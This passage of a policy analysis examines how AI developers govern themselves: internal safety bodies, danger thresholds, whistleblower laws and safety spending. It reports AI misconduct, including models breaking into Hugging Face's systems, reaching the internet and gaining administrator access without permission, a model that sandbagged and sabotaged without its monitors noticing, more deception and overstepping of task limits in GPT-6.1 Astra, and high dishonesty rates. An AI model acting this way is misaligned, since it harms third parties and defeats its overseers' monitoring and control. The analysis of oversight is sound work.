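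The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to a progress report published before the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). This comes closest of these arrangements to an internal veto over a particular model.

| Internal body | What it can block | Who can overrule or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing by itself; it recommends | The chief executive or a deputy, who also appoints its members |
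| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 rules) | A deployment, by withholding approval | The board, which oversees both the officer and the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A major release, until the company resolves its concerns | The full board, which sets up its committees |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No individual project; it elects directors | A large supermajority of shareholders |
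| An internal audit function | Nothing by itself; it reports to the board | Managers can reject its advice, and the board can let them |

### One decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that might be able to automate cyberattacks. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out who decides whether to release it.

Staff decide in advance what score on each automated test would be a warning sign, then run the tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group takes the scores into account but makes its own judgement. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper work, such as attacks by human experts or an outside evaluation.

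If the model has reached the High threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. Under the framework, the group should keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

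The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, because the framework denies the group the power to "filibuster".

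The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. But the framework does not expressly require leadership to tell the committee when it rejects the group's advice, so directors could miss a dispute unless they asked at the right moment or someone told them. Employees can play a small role by requesting a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. An employee who saw a warning in the summary before the launch went ahead would know that leadership had overruled the group.

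There is a reasonable case for having safety specialists advise while one executive decides. Specialists with a veto might block useful products to protect themselves from blame, and having a single decision-maker makes it clear who is responsible. But that executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. The specialists' independence matters least when those pressures are strongest, because an executive who badly wants to launch can overrule them.

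OpenAI does not appear to have changed this chain of command since. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. This document exists alongside the Preparedness Framework, and under it the Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated to 2023. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing framework to judge Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. At the end of that month it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, and no replacement for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

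The September announcement about Astra describes test results and safeguards in detail but does not mention what the advisory group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. The process may have worked as intended, but an outsider could not tell from the announcement whether anyone had objected.

Staff have more direct power over a running experiment than over a release decision, where doubts lead to a discussion that the chief executive settles. Under rules OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule helps only if the monitoring is running and detects the problem. It covers individual incidents and gives no team the power to end a research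 programme.

### What internal audit could add

An internal audit function could check whether such procedures work in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes an arrangement in which the head of audit reports directly to the board and proposes a plan of what to examine, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. The auditors work separately from the product and safety teams, and their rewards do not depend on developing or launching models. A safety engineer who becomes an auditor would have to wait before examining controls they had recently helped design.

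The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. A model audit might check whether the tests for dangerous abilities detect them. A systems audit might check whether monitoring would catch someone misusing an unreleased model. A governance audit could trace the process described above, comparing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations with what leadership did and looking for launches without the required sign-off.

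Governance audits are the cheapest of these because they rely mostly on documents and interviews, but they can also give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited. An auditor who read only the documents could have missed the unpatched vulnerabilities.

Auditors need to see how people work in practice. Professional standards call for unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, but at a frontier developer, each additional person with access to model weights adds a security risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* therefore suggests giving auditors different levels of access and keeping the most sensitive material in a monitored room with no external network connection. If the auditors still cannot see enough,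 they should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. An outside firm is usually more independent but knows the company less well. Hiring one also means sharing sensitive information outside the company, and the firm may want to sell the company other services. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* favours a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

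None of these arrangements lets an auditor stop a launch. Auditors rate how serious a problem is and recommend a remedy, managers respond, and the auditors follow up. Audits are also slow by the industry's standards. Companies typically audit even high-risk areas only once a year, and an urgent review takes six to eight weeks, while major frontier models were released roughly every 110 days. An internal auditor will therefore often be examining the process that approved the last model while the company prepares to release the next one.

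Audit helps most with the board's lack of information. If auditors found that leadership had repeatedly ignored warnings, directors could no longer say they did not know. But directors would still need to be willing to confront the chief executive and able to win.

### When OpenAI's board tried to use its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On paper, few companies have had a stronger internal check than this board. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, its legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and shareholders had no vote that could overrule it.

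Altman had his job back within five days. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors behind the dismissal, lost their board seats.

The episode is limited evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because this board was not trying to stop one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later described a problem closer to safety oversight. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the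 company's safety processes. If she is right, the board was struggling to do its job long before it tried to dismiss him.

The reversal does show that a board's legal authority has little force if the staff and the main investor are prepared to leave together. Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, since a planned sale of their shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion. But the board gave them very little explanation, and many may sincerely have thought it was destroying a company they believed in. A board that stopped a clearly dangerous model and published its evidence might get more support.

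In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley argued that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments needed to start building effective regulation. They had once hoped that OpenAI's unusual structure would let it govern itself. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dispute, replied in the same magazine that the outside review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman.

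Toner and McCauley had lost a bitter fight, so they were hardly neutral, and neither were the directors who replaced them. But the former directors' argument depends on their having had the formal power to dismiss Altman and being unable to make the decision last a week, not on whether they were right to dismiss him.

Reorganisation can be a less visible way to weaken an internal check. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The reported reason was that the company was streamlining before a stock market listing.

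OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to both accounts, as Constantin notes, senior staff in different teams were now responsible for different risks. The accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still existed, and the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

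Under the new arrangement, specialists inside other teams may notice problems sooner. But it leaves fewer people whose main job is to look at all the catastrophic risks together, and it could make the specialists dependent on managers with products to deliver. Who sets the specialists' pay and promotion would matter more than what the company calls the team, but no public account gives that information.

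In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a prominent critic of the industry's safety record, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board to serve on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Directors like him should make the committee harder to mislead. Even so, he wrote that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

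### Can employees be the check?

Employees without a seat on a committee can still put pressure on their company by objecting, refusing some of the work, leaving, or telling someone outside. A frontier developer depends on a small number of people, and they have unusual bargaining power because rivals would gladly hire them. The clearest demonstration so far is the 2023 letter at OpenAI, but the staff there used that power to defeat the board, the company's main internal check.

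*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter to the US government, had more than 1,100 signatories (more than 1,300 by Fudenberg and Koh's count). That was far more than the 2023 letter had, but the signatories came from many companies and did not threaten to leave. The 2026 letter could influence governments and embarrass executives, but it did not stop any project, and its signatories were not asked to stop working on one.

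Individual employees may be most useful as sources of information. They may know that a manager cancelled a test, which an auditor reviewing only completed tests would miss. They also know whether a deadline changed after a bad result, and whether people routinely work around a control that seems excellent in the documentation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests using interviews and internal communications to find such gaps. It cites Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of day-to-day operations found that people had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

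Employees who speak up can lose a lot of money. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company or even mention the agreement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

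The threat could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. It also applied to the people who knew the most and no longer had a job to protect. Because the agreements were secret, directors and outsiders could easily have mistaken that silence for satisfaction.

Dropping those terms removed only one deterrent. A whistleblower may still fear losing future work in a small industry, breaching confidentiality, or revealing details that would help an attacker. The danger may also be uncertain, and an employee who sees only part of a project may not know whether someone else has already dealt with it. In their June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

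California's SB 53 partly fills that gap by protecting staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority to investigate. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on more general employment law.

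Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the company must send monthly updates to any employee who reports a concern and give its officers and directors a summary of reports every quarter. Employees can also use a state hotline. These duties begin on 1 January 2027. The firm presents the internal channel as an advance on California's SB 53, although that law contains a very similar one. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

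The quarterly summaries could give directors regular news of disputes that the chief executive might prefer to settle alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not guarantee this. The summaries' value will depend on how much detail they keep. The laws also set a high threshold for danger. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A worried employee will often have something much less definite to report, such as a rushed evaluation or a manager who keeps postponing a security fix.

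Employees could tell outside assessors about such things without having to become whistleblowers. OpenAI's November 2026 protocols for its embedded assessors include discussions with employees. Those discussions will reveal more if the assessors choose whom to speak to and no manager is in the room.

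## Have AI companies respected their own danger thresholds?

AI companies have a mixed record of respecting their own danger thresholds. They have sometimes delayed or cancelled models that worried them. But xAI released a model that failed the company's published test, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and OpenAI did not recognise how dangerous one of its models was until the model had helped break into another company. In each case, the company itself judged whether it had kept to its rules.

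Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, because earlier models rarely came close to a threshold. As late as April 2025, OpenAI thought that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

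Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

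The rule's effect depends on how OpenAI interprets it. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. It also decides when the halt ends, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards it considers good enough. It had not specified them when it published the rule.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, called the Critical threshold extremely high and the lower High threshold vague. It also noted that a model generally has to automate cyberattacks to reach High, although a model could make human hackers far more effective well before that.

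The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI again decides whether it has met most of them.

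### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists several safeguards for such a model, including protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. This protection should catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions.

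Safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping extra protection for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed this protection only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*).

The framework's wording gives OpenAI limited support. It mentions high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in a column describing the risk, but the next column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition. A separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High or Critical in any category. That entry is in the row about long-range autonomy, so it could apply to every such model or only to those with long-range autonomy.

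OpenAI's reading has a reasonable purpose, since a model that soon gets stuck without human help has less opportunity to cause trouble. But it is the narrower reading and required less of the company. An independent judge might have accepted it, but OpenAI was interpreting its own promise after critics had accused the company of breaking it.

In February, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, warned that OpenAI might have skipped the safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, he argued that a model that could work alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

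### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, not Critical. In tests, the model could not carry out an autonomous attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. Yet in July 2026 Sol, together with a more capable research model, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Several outside experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI had a Critical model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the research model very much appeared to meet the definition. Johnson thought a plain reading of the definition supported that conclusion, but he also saw how OpenAI could dispute it. For example, the flaws the models exploited might not have covered "all severity levels" if the definition required deeper control of a computer's operating system.

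OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model was Critical. It promised a technical report, and in a July statement it said it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical and called it the first model at that level, so it had evidently not given the research model the same rating. It had, however, deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, in effect stopping that model's development without applying the rule.

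The promised report appeared on 26 August. OpenAI admitted in the report's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that it had missed warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw a model reaching the internet and communicating with other models in ways OpenAI had not allowed. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. They fixed the problem they had found, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

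OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had tools that monitored models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimated that the version of these tools it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The earlier tools may not have done as well, because OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitoring by the time it was using the August version.

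Part of the problem was that OpenAI tested its models without some of the protections that customers' versions have, because it wanted to know how capable they were at their most dangerous. This is a sensible approach, but the test itself then needs strong safeguards, even before anyone knows the result. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

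The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require such protection. It mainly covers models that OpenAI plans to deploy, but it also covers important agents that only staff use. OpenAI can also apply it to a model partway through development if the company expects a severe risk. Protection for a research prototype that nobody planned to release therefore depended on OpenAI foreseeing the danger, and OpenAI had underestimated the model.

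### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI reacted much faster to the next warning. On 7 August, after a few days of strong test results, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

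This was a good use of a threshold. OpenAI acted on suspicion without waiting for proof, told the public, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. But it paused only some training, and after two weeks it continued smaller-scale work under the new controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, announced four days later that Astra was Critical, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

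Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt further development" means. A defender of the company could say that the halt applies only until adequate safeguards exist, and that OpenAI had them in place by the time it confirmed the rating. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI kept developing a model it suspected was Critical while still working out those safeguards. The wording does not specify whether suspicion alone requires a halt.

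In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Sixteen months later, a model reached that level before the update, and OpenAI released it under the old framework. The expectation was not quite a promise, but an updated framework would have given outsiders a standard for judging the release.

The case for releasing Astra rested largely on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

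OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported less reassuring results. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors catching it. OpenAI stressed that these behaviours were mostly instructed, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. But the model had become harder to monitor, and monitoring was one of the safeguards that made its release acceptable.

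Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results less than a month after the release. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, in the AI publication Transformer, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in reality. Robert Kirk, who led the institute's alignment testing team, still found the results concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

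OpenAI's tests and the institute's covered different situations, so both sets of results could be accurate. A model can pass a test based on the last accident and still behave badly in another setting. The institute's findings do not show that OpenAI broke its rule, but they cast some doubt on OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model's results in alignment testing were not good enough. Compared with its predecessors, it showed more deception and was likelier to overstep the limits of its task.

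OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the best evidence that a developer will restrain itself. No known accident involving the model forced the company to act. The Preparedness Framework asks for safeguards against misalignment but does not specify a level of deception at which OpenAI must cancel a release, so outsiders would have struggled to prove that the company had broken a rule if it had released the model.

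The same vagueness makes the decision hard to repeat or check. OpenAI said it would keep using the underlying model to build later versions while it worked on the problems. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The system card still used the High and Critical levels, three months after OpenAI had said it would revise the framework that defines them.

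The tests had at least led OpenAI to change its plans, and seven weeks may have been enough to fix the alignment problems. But the public had no fixed standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed and GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a clearer promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stronger safeguards than the last. If Anthropic's models became too capable for the safeguards it could provide, the company would pause training of more powerful models until its safeguards were sufficient.

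In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards. It had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had made the security standard for that level easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model.

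On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic said that it often could not tell from evaluations whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped its example would encourage. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state attackers. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

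The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets nonbinding public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It also publishes Risk Reports every few months, with outside review in some circumstances. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 3.1, released in April, clarified that the company could also pause whenever it thought this was right, but did not require it to.

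Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who wrote the 2024 Carnegie article on danger thresholds, defended the new policy. He argued that a company that has promised to pause is under pressure to decide that its model has not crossed the threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough. Without that pressure, he said, the company can be more candid about the risks. He also worried that rigid requirements would make staff work on meeting them even when other work would reduce risk more, and that a pause by one company might achieve little if other developers carried on.

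Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen an early draft. He told *TIME* that the change showed how poorly prepared society was for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without a clear threshold, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Karnofsky is probably right that a company is tempted to interpret the evidence in its own favour when a promise is hard to keep. OpenAI's narrow reading of its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex fits that worry. But this is also a reason to let someone outside the company interpret the promise. Dropping the promise would remove that temptation, but the company would also lose a reason to stop.

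The case against pausing alone is weaker than Anthropic suggests. In Gan's model of the AI race, one company slowing down alone still reduced the risk, though much less than a common rule did. A public promise to pause may also help rivals cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can restrain themselves only if each expects the others to do the same, and Anthropic has now told its competitors that it will probably keep going if they do not pause.

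Anthropic can still limit a model's release without the promise. It considered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, so in April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, mainly to help them find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, before the model had caused any known public harm. But the restriction did not stop Anthropic from using or improving the model itself.

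### Clear numbers at xAI and late reports at Google

xAI had an unusually precise threshold. Its August 2025 Risk Management Framework required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before deployment. MASK is a set of tests that puts pressure on a model to lie and checks whether its answers contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. A limit of 50% is generous, since a model could pass while lying in almost half of the tests.

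Later that month, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's model card gave its dishonesty rate as 71.9%. The company said this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

That explanation is weak. The framework did not exempt coding models from the limit, and honesty matters in coding too, because a programmer needs to know if an agent has skipped a test, deleted a file or failed to fix a bug. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the score, since outsiders could not have spotted the problem otherwise. But it released the model after finding that it failed to meet the limit xAI itself had set.

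At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Google joined other companies in promising to be open about how they assessed and managed serious risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025, but did not publish the model's safety report, called a model card, until 16 April. Google said the March release was experimental and that it published such reports when a model became generally available.

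The public could already use the model, regardless of what Google called the release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise, while Google maintained that it was meeting its public commitments. Because the report came late, people could not use it to check Google's conclusions before the model reached the public. The delay does not show that the model was dangerous or that Google had not tested it.

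The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. These grades partly reflect what the panel thinks companies ought to do, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke its own rules. But the grades suggest that a developer could keep every promise and still be poorly prepared.

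### What went wrong in each case

The cases involve different problems, and one remedy would not fix them all. The table lists the main problem in each.

| Case | Who interpreted the rule | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | A narrow reading of when safeguards apply |
| The research model in the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Danger not measured in time |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Vague wording about when to halt and when to resume |
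| The promise to pause | Anthropic | A changed rule |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | A narrow reading, after the model had failed a clear test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Safety results published late |

Precise thresholds make violations easier to see, but they do not ensure that companies comply. Clearer wording would have helped most with Astra, because outsiders could have compared OpenAI's safeguards with a Critical standard if the company had defined one in advance. xAI had the clearest threshold, a single number, and still found a reason to release a model that failed it.

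Anthropic's case is harder to judge. It announced that it was dropping the promise and explained why, which is more honest than keeping a rule and quietly evading it. But a rule that a company can remove when it becomes burdensome offers little protection when protection matters most. A law could prevent the company from removing the rule, or at least require it to give notice long before the change takes effect.

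The Hugging Face case is the most worrying. In the other cases, outsiders could at least argue about a published rule, score or report, but here OpenAI did not know what its model could do until the model had harmed someone else. Even a company determined to obey its thresholds could make this mistake. OpenAI needed to test and monitor the model earlier, or give outsiders enough access to notice that it was not doing so.

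### Did the pauses come from self-restraint?

OpenAI paused training, restricted Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic limited its release of Mythos Preview. These decisions are evidence that a developer can hold back without an order from a regulator. The companies lost time or sales as a result, and a company that cared only about the next launch would probably have avoided at least some of them.

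However, OpenAI paused training only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the pause could only prevent later accidents. The restrictions on Astra came before any known harm from that model, but less than three weeks after OpenAI had publicly admitted its part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that an internal model from the same family as Astra had gained administrator access without permission during a separate test. OpenAI therefore had recent reasons to be cautious. GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview are better examples of restraint before harm.

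OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists, who were asking whether it had broken its own rules, and from safety groups, who were publicly accusing it of doing so. Axios reported that OpenAI and other developers faced growing scrutiny, but also that OpenAI denied its new safeguards were simply a reaction to the break-in. The company said it was raising its standards because models were becoming more capable. Outside pressure and more capable models could both have played a part, and the decision could be a good one whatever the motives. But if OpenAI was careful partly because of the scrutiny, it might become less careful if the scrutiny faded.

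OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite commercial pressure to release it. Jackson notes that the cancellation came just before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. He rejects the suspicion that the announcement was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about the safety of AI models and OpenAI had little reason to expect that more bad news would help it.

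Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right choice and deserves credit for it, but he argues that a private company should not have been making the choice. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI kept behaving sensibly, Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and the companies further behind would have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

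OpenAI ran the tests that exposed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and its staff knew the model far better than any official did, so a government might have made a worse decision than the company did. But a government could require a company to run such tests and share the results, then make the final decision itself. This would use the company's knowledge without letting it ignore inconvenient results.

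The pauses so far have also been short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run by the end of August and released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can accept a few weeks' delay without losing its position among competitors. Holding back would be much more expensive if making a model safe took a year and a rival was selling a better one in the meantime.

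## Have AI companies kept up heavy safety spending?

No frontier developer has publicly shown that it spends heavily on safety year after year. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to one safety problem, but according to press accounts, the team working on it got a small fraction of that. Anthropic has published a figure for a single week, when about 6% of the computing power it used for research went to safety. Some companies took on larger costs in 2026, but it is too early to know whether they will keep paying them.

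### How much is heavy?

The best-known benchmark for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Whether AI companies have kept up heavy safety spending depends on what people count, because a research budget includes salaries, chips and data. Safety researchers can often work on small models, so a company might give them a tenth of its research staff but only a fiftieth of its computing power. Other possible measures are testing time and the revenue a company gives up by delaying a product. The lost revenue is probably the best evidence of commitment, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

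It is also unclear how much protection a larger share would buy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that half of a company's learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If safety starts with 5% of computing power and moves to s%, the speed of learning changes by a factor of:

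0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5)

Under Gan's formula, raising the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about 21%, and raising it to one-third does so by about 79%. Gan chose the formula for illustration, and nobody has measured the real relationship.

Safety work reduces risk more when a company does it early than when it waits for its models to become obviously dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, raising safety's share from 5% to about 15% leaves customers worse off but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the company does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss to customers, because early discoveries reduce every later risk.

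### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 20% of its total in 2023, though many people understood this as 20% of everything it would have. The actual promise was much smaller because the company's computing power was growing fast. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of it after one year and 1.25% after four. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, the promised share would fall to 1.25% in two years.

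OpenAI does not seem to have given its safety team even the computing power it promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received it. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

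A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. These accounts rely heavily on insiders' recollections, which OpenAI could confirm or refute by publishing its records of computing use.

After US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Sam Altman said in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This broader commitment is much easier to meet, because a company could count work it needs for its products anyway, such as training a chatbot to refuse abusive requests, and still do very little research on controlling superhuman AI.

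The number of safety staff also fell, by one former employee's count. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and that about 16 remained. His figures depended on whose work he counted as safety work. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left that August, joined Anthropic, so a rival gained some of the staff OpenAI lost.

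### What Anthropic's 6% means

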